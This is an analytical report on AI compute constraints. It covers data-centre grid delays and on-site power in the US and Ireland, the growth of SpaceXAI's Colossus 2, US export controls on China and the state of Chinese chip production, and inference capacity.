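Texas is one of the faster places to build. Epoch AI recorded no working chips at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene in June 2025, but about 130,000 H100 equivalents that September. By November 2026 the site had 824 MW of power for its computing hardware. However, the landowner had spent years preparing the site before OpenAI arrived, so a developer starting from nothing should expect a longer wait. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas among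 the markets where planned projects far exceed what the grid can support. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency. Researchers at Cornell University estimate that data centres raised wholesale power prices around Dallas and Fort Worth by nearly 17% in 2025.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and some of the longest waits for grid power. In 2024 the local utility, Dominion Energy, told developers of sites above 100 MW that they could wait up to seven years, until 2031, for full power. Virginia is also short of generation at peak hours. Its grid operator, PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to reserve generating capacity in advance. The auction in December 2025, for the year starting in June 2027, secured about 6.6 GW less than PJM's reliability target. The target includes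 a large safety margin, so blackouts aren't certain, but PJM has little room for new customers that insist on full power at all times.

Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and most of them are around Dublin. EirGrid, the grid operator, largely stopped accepting new ones there in the early 2020s and indicated that the pause would last until 2028, a wait of about six years for anyone who applied at the start. In December 2025 the Irish regulator said new data centres could connect if they provide enough generation or storage, on or near the site, to match their demand.

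The IEA expects connection problems elsewhere too. According to 张, the agency says that building every planned project would push demand in some of the main growth markets above today's peak. Fewer than 100 large AI sites would need 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Many of those plans are speculative, so the total is a poor forecast, but serious projects still have to wait while grid operators study the rest.

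### Ways round the queue

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection usually orders its own generators, runs the first data halls on them, and keeps its place in the queue. When the utility finishes the line, the generators become backup or move to another site. The industry calls this "bring your own power", and some US states now require it. The costs and lead times below are approximate figures that vendors and analysts quoted in 2025, and the costs exclude fuel.

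| Method | Lead time | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3–7 years | $2,000–2,500 per kW for a complete plant | Order backlog, air permits |
| Small turbines and piston engines | 1–3 years | $1,700–2,000 per kW | Pollution, noise, air permits |
| Fuel cells | A few months to a year | $3,000–4,000 per kW | Price, factory output |
| Batteries | About a year | $200–250 per kWh | Run down within hours |
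| Agreement to cut load | Months, if the utility offers one | Lost computing time or backup power | Depends on the utility's rules |

Gas turbines burn gas to spin a generator. The largest are the most efficient, but three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of them. Worldwide orders rose by 70% in 2025, and by the end of that year GE Vernova had sold nearly all its production slots through 2028. A developer who orders a large turbine today therefore can't have it running by the end of 2027. Smaller turbines, some of them mounted on trailers, and piston engines like those in ships arrive sooner, but they burn more gas for each unit of electricity, and a large site needs dozens of them.

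The site also needs spare generators, because generators sometimes break down and there is no grid connection as backup. The IEA finds that on-site gas plants need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre draws. For a 1 GW data centre, that means 1.3–1.7 GW of generators, or about $2.6–3.4 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. This is expensive for a power plant, but far less than the tens of billions of dollars that chips cost for a site of that size. A company that expects to earn several billion dollars a year from those chips can justify buying the generators even if they bring the opening forward by only a year.

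Air permits can take longer than installation. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year after receiving a complete application to decide whether to permit a large new source of pollution. Some developers have tried to avoid this wait by calling their turbines temporary. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, environmental groups counted more than 30 turbines before the county health department approved a permit for 15 in July 2025. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary turbines also power the developer's later expansion. These turbines have led to further fights over permits and pollution.

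Developers plan far more on-site gas capacity than they are likely to build soon. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. The IEA estimated in April that 15–27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, about 8–15% of that total. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects the agency tracks. It doubts that on-site gas is a faster route at scale, given the shortage of turbines. Individual companies have saved time with it, partly by buying turbines early or second-hand, but later buyers can't all do the same.

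Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, so air permits for them tend to be easier to get. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centres, says it can deliver 50 MW in about 90 days. Fuel cells cost up to twice as much as small turbines. Bloom planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, enough for one or two of the largest campuses.

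Batteries can make a small or unreliable grid connection more useful, but they can't replace a missing one because they don't generate electricity. A four-hour battery for a site with a 1 GW load costs about $0.8–1 billion. It lets the site stop drawing from the grid during a summer evening peak and recharge overnight, but it would run out during a three-day cold spell. AI data centres need some batteries anyway, because their load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second as thousands of chips start or finish a step together. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Many of the cells come from China, so trade restrictions could disrupt the supply.

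The cheapest option is for data centres to agree to use less power when the grid is strained. In return, the utility connects them before finishing every upgrade, an arrangement known as a flexible or "non-firm" connection. To cut its load, a data centre can pause training runs, send requests to other sites or switch to batteries and generators. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates that US grids could supply 76 GW of new load if that load gave up an average of 0.25% of its yearly consumption, equal to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The study compares total generation with total demand and leaves out bottlenecks on local lines, so it shows how much flexibility could help with peak generation but gives little indication of whether the power could reach the data centres. An operator serving paying customers will be less willing to shut down than one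 running research experiments.

Developers usually combine these methods. Flexible connections and batteries can ease a shortage at peak hours by the end of 2027 because they use existing power plants. On-site generation can supply a site that lacks a power line, but mainly for companies that have already ordered the equipment.

### Local opposition and the November votes

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Polls suggest most Americans share their opposition. Gallup found in March that 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found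 that 61% did in the summer.

Their complaint about bills has some basis. The Cornell researchers found that data centres on four US grids paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion. Other customers bear much of the rest. According to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, officials at the utility Entergy in Louisiana have backed away from promises that its customers won't pay for the power infrastructure of one very large project.

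A local measure can block a project that still needs something from that town or county, such as rezoning, a building permit or a tax break. It can also deter developers who haven't yet chosen a site. It generally can't cancel permits for a building already under construction, overrule state regulators on power lines, or stop a developer from going to a friendlier county. Most of the capacity due by the end of 2027 is on sites where construction has already begun, so the votes will have more effect on 2028 and later. So far, AIAIAI.FYI's map shows 96 large sites operating or under construction, based on Epoch AI's data, and only eight that its editors list as contested, blocked or cancelled. The list of eight is surely incomplete, since projects that fail early leave little public record.

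Elected officials can matter more than ballot measures. In Cochise County, Arizona, SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW for a campus that Elon Musk has named Colossus 3, and the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote due on December 9. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and may use gas turbines until the upgrades are ready. If the $3.6 billion covers the whole request, the upgrades cost about $600 per kilowatt, less than a third of the price of an on-site gas plant. Developers use turbines to save time, so a cheaper grid connection doesn't help them if it arrives years later.

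### Colossus 2, from warehouse to gigawatt

Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used nearly every shortcut to build Colossus 2 in Memphis. It started with an existing warehouse, which saved months of construction, and put many of its gas turbines across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators let temporary units run for up to a year without a full air permit.

| Date | Progress at Colossus 2 |
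|---|---|
| February 2025 | Epoch AI's record begins, with no chips running |
| October 2025 | About 280,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | About 560,000 H100e |
| Early November 2026 | 946 MW for computing hardware |
| Late November 2026 | About 1,475,000 H100e |
| Early December 2026 | 1,246 MW for computing hardware, with a large grid connection in use |

The site therefore went from nothing to more than a gigawatt in about 21 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the November chip estimate, and 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* gives the December power figure. Together they imply about 1.18 million H100e per gigawatt, close to the rate for Nvidia's GB200, so the two figures are at least consistent.

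On December 1, The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the campus had connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, and added nearly a gigawatt of demand. The connection came more than a year after the first chips started work. Without its own generation, the company would have lost most of that year.

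The grid connection probably isn't enough even now. The power figures for Colossus 2 cover only IT power, which is the power used by the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for cooling and other losses, which gives 1.5–1.7 GW for the whole site at full load. The turbines would still have to supply at least half a gigawatt of that.

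Musk said on December 6 that the site's IT power would double within about 30 days, to roughly 2.5 GW. In its November ranking, Epoch AI expected the site to finish at 1,531 MW in 2027. Musk's companies have built faster than outsiders thought possible, but he has a long history of missed deadlines. Doubling the power in a month would mean adding about four times as much as the site appears to have gained in the previous month. Electrical capacity can also be ready before the chips arrive, so doubling IT power wouldn't necessarily double the computing done there.

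### How fast the largest sites are growing

Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to a September finding by Campos and Cottier summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Cottier's *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (2026). The ratio of record computing capacity to record power has therefore grown by about 40% a year, which matches the rate at which leading chips become more energy-efficient.

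The trend is based on only ten record-holding observations. When Cottier randomly varied the data centres' dates and sizes within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Estimates for single sites are also uncertain, and Epoch AI says its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its November ranking put Amazon's New Carlisle campus first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW, but the gap between them is much smaller than the likely error.

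In June, Cottier expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. In the data behind that forecast, Colossus 2 was projected to have 1.1 million H100e from July 2026. The next record would be 2 million at Google's Goodnight site in October 2027, followed by 3.5 million at QTS Cedar Rapids in November and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028.

No other site has overtaken Colossus 2 by a wide margin, so the forecast has held so far. But Colossus 2 is now about a third larger than the size Cottier used. If Musk does double its power and fills the new space with similar chips, it will have about 3 million H100e, and Goodnight will no longer set a record. The forecast was also about known projects, and Epoch AI's dataset, which is still growing, covered an estimated 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March and 44% in September. Epoch AI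 could have missed a large site, but this is unlikely because its researchers look for the largest ones first.

The world's total AI computing power could keep growing during a pause in single-site records, because several other campuses should reach or pass a gigawatt in 2027. A pause would matter most for training runs that need very large numbers of chips in one place.

### Will chips or power run out first?

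In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. He said it lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Nvidia benefits from this view, because a customer with a fixed amount of power has more reason to pay for the most efficient chip.

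The evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are a tighter limit than electricity, with wafers, packaging and memory all in short supply. Even the International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The main evidence against chips being the tighter limit is Broadcom's warning in September that customers might not have data centres ready for its chips.

Nadella was describing a shortage of buildings at Microsoft alone, and Microsoft has opened more since. Its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, for example, had no capacity running in January 2026 but about 450,000 H100e by April. In late 2026, a company that already has land, permits and a grid connection is probably waiting for chips.

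The balance could change during 2027. If sales follow the trend that You found, chip designers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, up from 13 million in 2025. The 2025 chips need about 11 GW at the GB200's efficiency, and data centres' average power use rose by about 8 GW that year. If the 2026 chips are 40% more efficient than the GB200 and add to consumption in the same proportion to their power needs, they will raise data centres' electricity use by about 130 TWh over a full year. Steady growth towards the IEA's figure for 2030 allows an increase of only about 75 TWh. The comparison is crude, because other computers use electricity too and chips enter service months after their sale. Still, the two trends are hard to reconcile, so either data centres will use more electricity than the IEA expects, or chip sales will slow, or more chips will end up in storage.

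Epoch AI's data-centre records can't show whether power or chips are the tighter limit, because Epoch usually infers the number of chips from a site's power capacity. A powered hall with no chips would look almost the same in the records as a full one. It would be most useful to compare the number of chips that companies have received but not switched on with the amount of powered space that is empty. If power is the tighter limit, unused chips will pile up, the time between sale and operation will lengthen, and owners will replace working H100s with newer chips. If chips are the tighter limit, some powered halls will be empty and owners will keep their old H100s running.

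## How far do export controls hold back Chinese AI developers?

Chinese AI developers face the same shortages of wafers, memory and packaging as everyone else, and US export controls further limit what they can buy. The controls have sharply reduced China's supply of computing power. Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, partly because Chinese developers have found several ways round the limits.

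### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of chips and tools need a licence. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, and a GB200 about 40,000.

A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 sets the current terms for exporting finished chips to China. BIS reviews exports case by case if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell chips don't. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that total shipments to China won't exceed half of US shipments of the same product. An independent American laboratory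 must also test samples from each shipment.

Since November 19, BIS has also controlled chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one too, though the rule exempts many American companies there.

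The US Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule applies to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so it covers South Korean memory as well.

The controls on chipmaking tools are less uniform. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but it can still buy many of the tools for joining and stacking chips. Epoch AI notes that the controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical connections in memory stacks but not the machines its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron, makes for the same purpose.

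Congress may soon tighten the rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review. An administration can change a BIS rule by itself but would need Congress to lift a ban written into law. Other Senate proposals would make the Commerce Department track AI chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

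### The H20 and H200 reversals

The US has repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Nvidia has designed new ones to comply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the early history, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the 2025 reversal.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts the A100; Nvidia offers China the A800 and H800, with slower networking |
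| October 2023 | US restricts those too; Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed |
| April 2025 | US halts H20 sales by requiring a licence |
| July 2025 | US promises to grant H20 licences |
| Late 2025 | US agrees to H200 sales |
| January 2026 | BIS sets the terms for H200 licences |
| August 2026 | China admits a limited number of H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China; US restricts remote access |

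The H200 approval led to few sales at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was also limiting purchases. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government began to approve imports case by case in August, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

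Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The same article says the US collected a 25% tariff by routing Nvidia's chips through American territory.

Nvidia's sales of licensed AI chips to China picked up before they stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors on November 17 that the company's forecast included no more of these sales. American law still allows Chinese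 companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia no longer ships them.

### Why memory limits Huawei more than logic

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's mainly because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best lithography machines. SMIC prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimate that less than 50% of SMIC's 7 nm dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

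Huawei can partly compensate for export controls by changing its chip designs. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the previous model. Huawei made the dies smaller because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, but SMIC can make it in large numbers.

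A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to design around. The Chinese memory maker CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that it will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has kept production going with old stock, smuggled memory and LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory with lower bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026.

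| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | LPDDR, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a request, because prefill needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. This saves scarce HBM for the chips that generate answers.

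Together the 1.5 million chips provide about 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million from Nvidia, a gap of about 25-fold. The gap would be much wider if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI splits this larger gap into two parts:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Nvidia's lead in total compute | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

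The total lead is the product of the other two. Huawei's relative supply of memory improves more than sixfold, but its relative output of computing power only doubles, because Nvidia's chips get faster at the same time.

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028, little more than its output from all sources in 2026. Chips with LPDDR would add to that total, but they suit fewer kinds of work.

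The 2028 estimate depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its next chips. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for the Rubin Ultra, but reported designs range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. At 1 terabyte, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead would be much smaller. Nvidia's lead over Huawei's HBM-based production also falls from 71-fold to 32-fold when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a model.

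### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's large AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, where builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to about 81,000 in August 2026, on 170 MW of IT power. Its August capacity was 5–6% of the roughly 1,475,000 H100e that Colossus 2, the largest US site, had in late November, and 7% of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI had projected for Colossus 2 in July.

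Horinger's older Huawei chips also use about 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of compute as Colossus 2. The H200s that Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter may have added about as much compute as the whole Horinger site.

The national total is less certain. ChinaTalk added up every known source and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
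|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk made a separate estimate based on how much computing Chinese models seem to need, and got nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about activity that companies try to hide.

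China has about 1.8 million H100e, excluding rented chips, or 9% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nearly all of this computing power dates from after October 2022, when the controls began, so China's share of what has been added since then is also about 10%. Including rented chips raises that share to 14%.

### Smuggling and renting abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 312,000 H100s into China in 2025, more than twice the estimate for 2024. Its figure for 2025 was 240,000 until news emerged of a $2.6 billion scheme involving executives at the server maker Supermicro. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, and other cases are probably still secret.

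Smuggled chips are harder to use in large clusters because Nvidia won't repair them. Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this problem, since Huawei can build it into its own products, but it wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia either. Epoch AI considered an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise to the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's.

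Before the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei also bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, despite the controls. BIS's November rule makes such purchases harder by requiring factories to provide more evidence about chips whose designers BIS hasn't approved.

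Renting chips in Malaysia and other countries has been Chinese companies' largest way around the export controls, and it was mostly legal until November. A developer can train a model in Malaysia and send home the result, because the chips in a training cluster exchange data mainly with each other. The delay in sending data to China, which makes ChinaTalk doubt that rented chips are much use for large training runs, should therefore matter little. Technopolis News reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who says this may have happened abroad.

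If the US fully enforced the new rule, China could lose more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates. But suppliers may find it hard to tell who ultimately uses their chips. ABC News reports that the US is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Kress says other customers' unfilled orders will make up the loss. If so, the rule will redirect computing power away from Chinese developers without reducing the world total.

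### Training models on Ascend chips

DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips when it released a preview in April 2026. Reuters later reported that the company had used Ascend chips for some of the training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that this could mean several things. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, needs a lot of computing power and constant communication between chips. Post-training, which improves the pre-trained model, consists largely of running the model many times and scoring its answers, so weaker chips can do much of the work.

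According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had access to about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds that this four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models, but that training takes eight to ten Huawei Ascend chips to match one Nvidia GB300. He concludes that 16,000 chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

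DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes the failure to Huawei's software being much less mature than Nvidia's.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has had more success. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

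6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the model used every parameter for every token, it would need 33 times as much computation. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account plausible, though outsiders can't verify it. He thinks LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best American models.

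Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 49 days. On the same assumptions, a run the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take the same chips more than five years. Chinese developers can therefore train large models on domestic chips, but only if their designs need far less compute than GPT-6 Astra.

### Distillation

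Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the training and experiments behind those outputs. But a developer that uses distillation still needs chips for its own training and for serving customers, and the method works best while a stronger model is available to learn from.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere use distillation, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and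 Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much it matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both could be right about different companies. No public study has measured how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

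### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead in computing power compounds, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and build better models, which then help with the next round of research. Opponents argue that the controls push Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips, improve its software and find more efficient methods. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, had a large commercial interest in selling chips to China, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country."

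The hardware evidence mostly supports the first view. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24% a year, compared with 13% elsewhere. They thought China might catch up within one generation, but warned that the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could prevent it. At the time, Nvidia's best chip had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's, but in late 2026 Nvidia's Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

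Chinese production has grown quickly too. Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei improve its software by reporting faults, much as American developers do for Nvidia. The Chinese government limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even after the US allowed them, so it would probably have supported domestic chips even without US export controls. Relaxing the controls might therefore do little to slow China's move towards self-sufficiency.

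The gap between the best American and Chinese models gives less support to either side. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap should have widened steadily if the American lead were compounding strongly, or closed if the controls had mainly helped China.

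It is hard to know how much of the seven-month gap is due to the controls, because American developers also spend more and might have led anyway. Chinese developers have also had smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so the gap doesn't show what would happen if the controls worked fully. The HBM stockpile lasted into 2026 and the limits on renting are only weeks old, so the gap in 2027 will be a better test. Even then, distillation could keep the gap small if Chinese developers fall further behind in computing power.

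### Why electricity doesn't make up for scarce chips

China uses more than a third of the world's electricity and can often get power to new data centres faster than the US can, which makes it easier to run less efficient chips. The gap in energy efficiency may also be smaller than Horinger suggests, because Cunningham estimates that the newer Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300 when running a model.

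But extra electricity is only useful if there are chips to use it. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.9 GW. Running non-stop, they would use about 16 TWh a year, less than 0.2% of China's electricity consumption.

Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build and equip. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its computing hardware uses about $100 million of electricity a year, less than 2% of that cost, so even free electricity wouldn't save enough to buy many more chips.

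Electricity could become a real advantage for China once it makes much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could produce chips equivalent to 12–18 million H100s in 2030. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need 25–38 GW, which would be far harder to supply in the US than in China. Huawei won't have enough HBM to make chips on that scale before 2028.

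## Is there enough computing power to serve the people who want to use AI?

In late 2025 the world had enough chips to answer every ordinary AI request, but perhaps not enough for long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Individual developers still ran short of computing power. In spring 2026 Anthropic reduced how much its subscribers could do at busy times. The cost of renting chips rose until the autumn, then fell in November.

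Users can face a shortage of computing power while training carries on as normal. A developer chooses when a training run starts and how many chips it gets, but has no such control over when customers use its models. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that inference peaks when people are awake, while training runs continuously. The number of users and the amount each one uses AI are also both growing. If both rise tenfold, the developer needs close to 100 times as much compute. It has to book chips and data centres long before it knows how many customers it will have, and if it books too many, it pays for idle ones. It can move chips from research to customers, but that slows work on the next model.

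Flat-rate subscriptions make the problem worse. A subscriber who uses an AI model ten times as much as another costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee.

### Reading the input and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every input token (a short word or part of one). In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. It reuses the stored results, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each token it writes.

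Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives timings for both stages on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model is Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters, and each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

In prefill, the rack reads the model once for all the input tokens. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request. With 100 requests at a time, the rack spends 100 milliseconds calculating and only about 1 millisecond moving data, so arithmetic limits the speed.

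Decode is different because each new token depends on the one before it. The rack has to read the model again for every token, which takes about 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. It also has to read each user's KV cache, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic for 100 users takes 50 milliseconds at most, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory.

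Operators get around this by serving many people at once, since one reading of the model can produce a token for each of them. They also use the idle processors to start on the next group's inputs, a technique called chunked prefill. The total time then depends on whichever takes longer, all the arithmetic or all the data movement:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × users, 869 + 0.5 × users)

| Users served together | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Output of the rack | Speed for each user |
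|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 tokens a second | 1,090 tokens a second |
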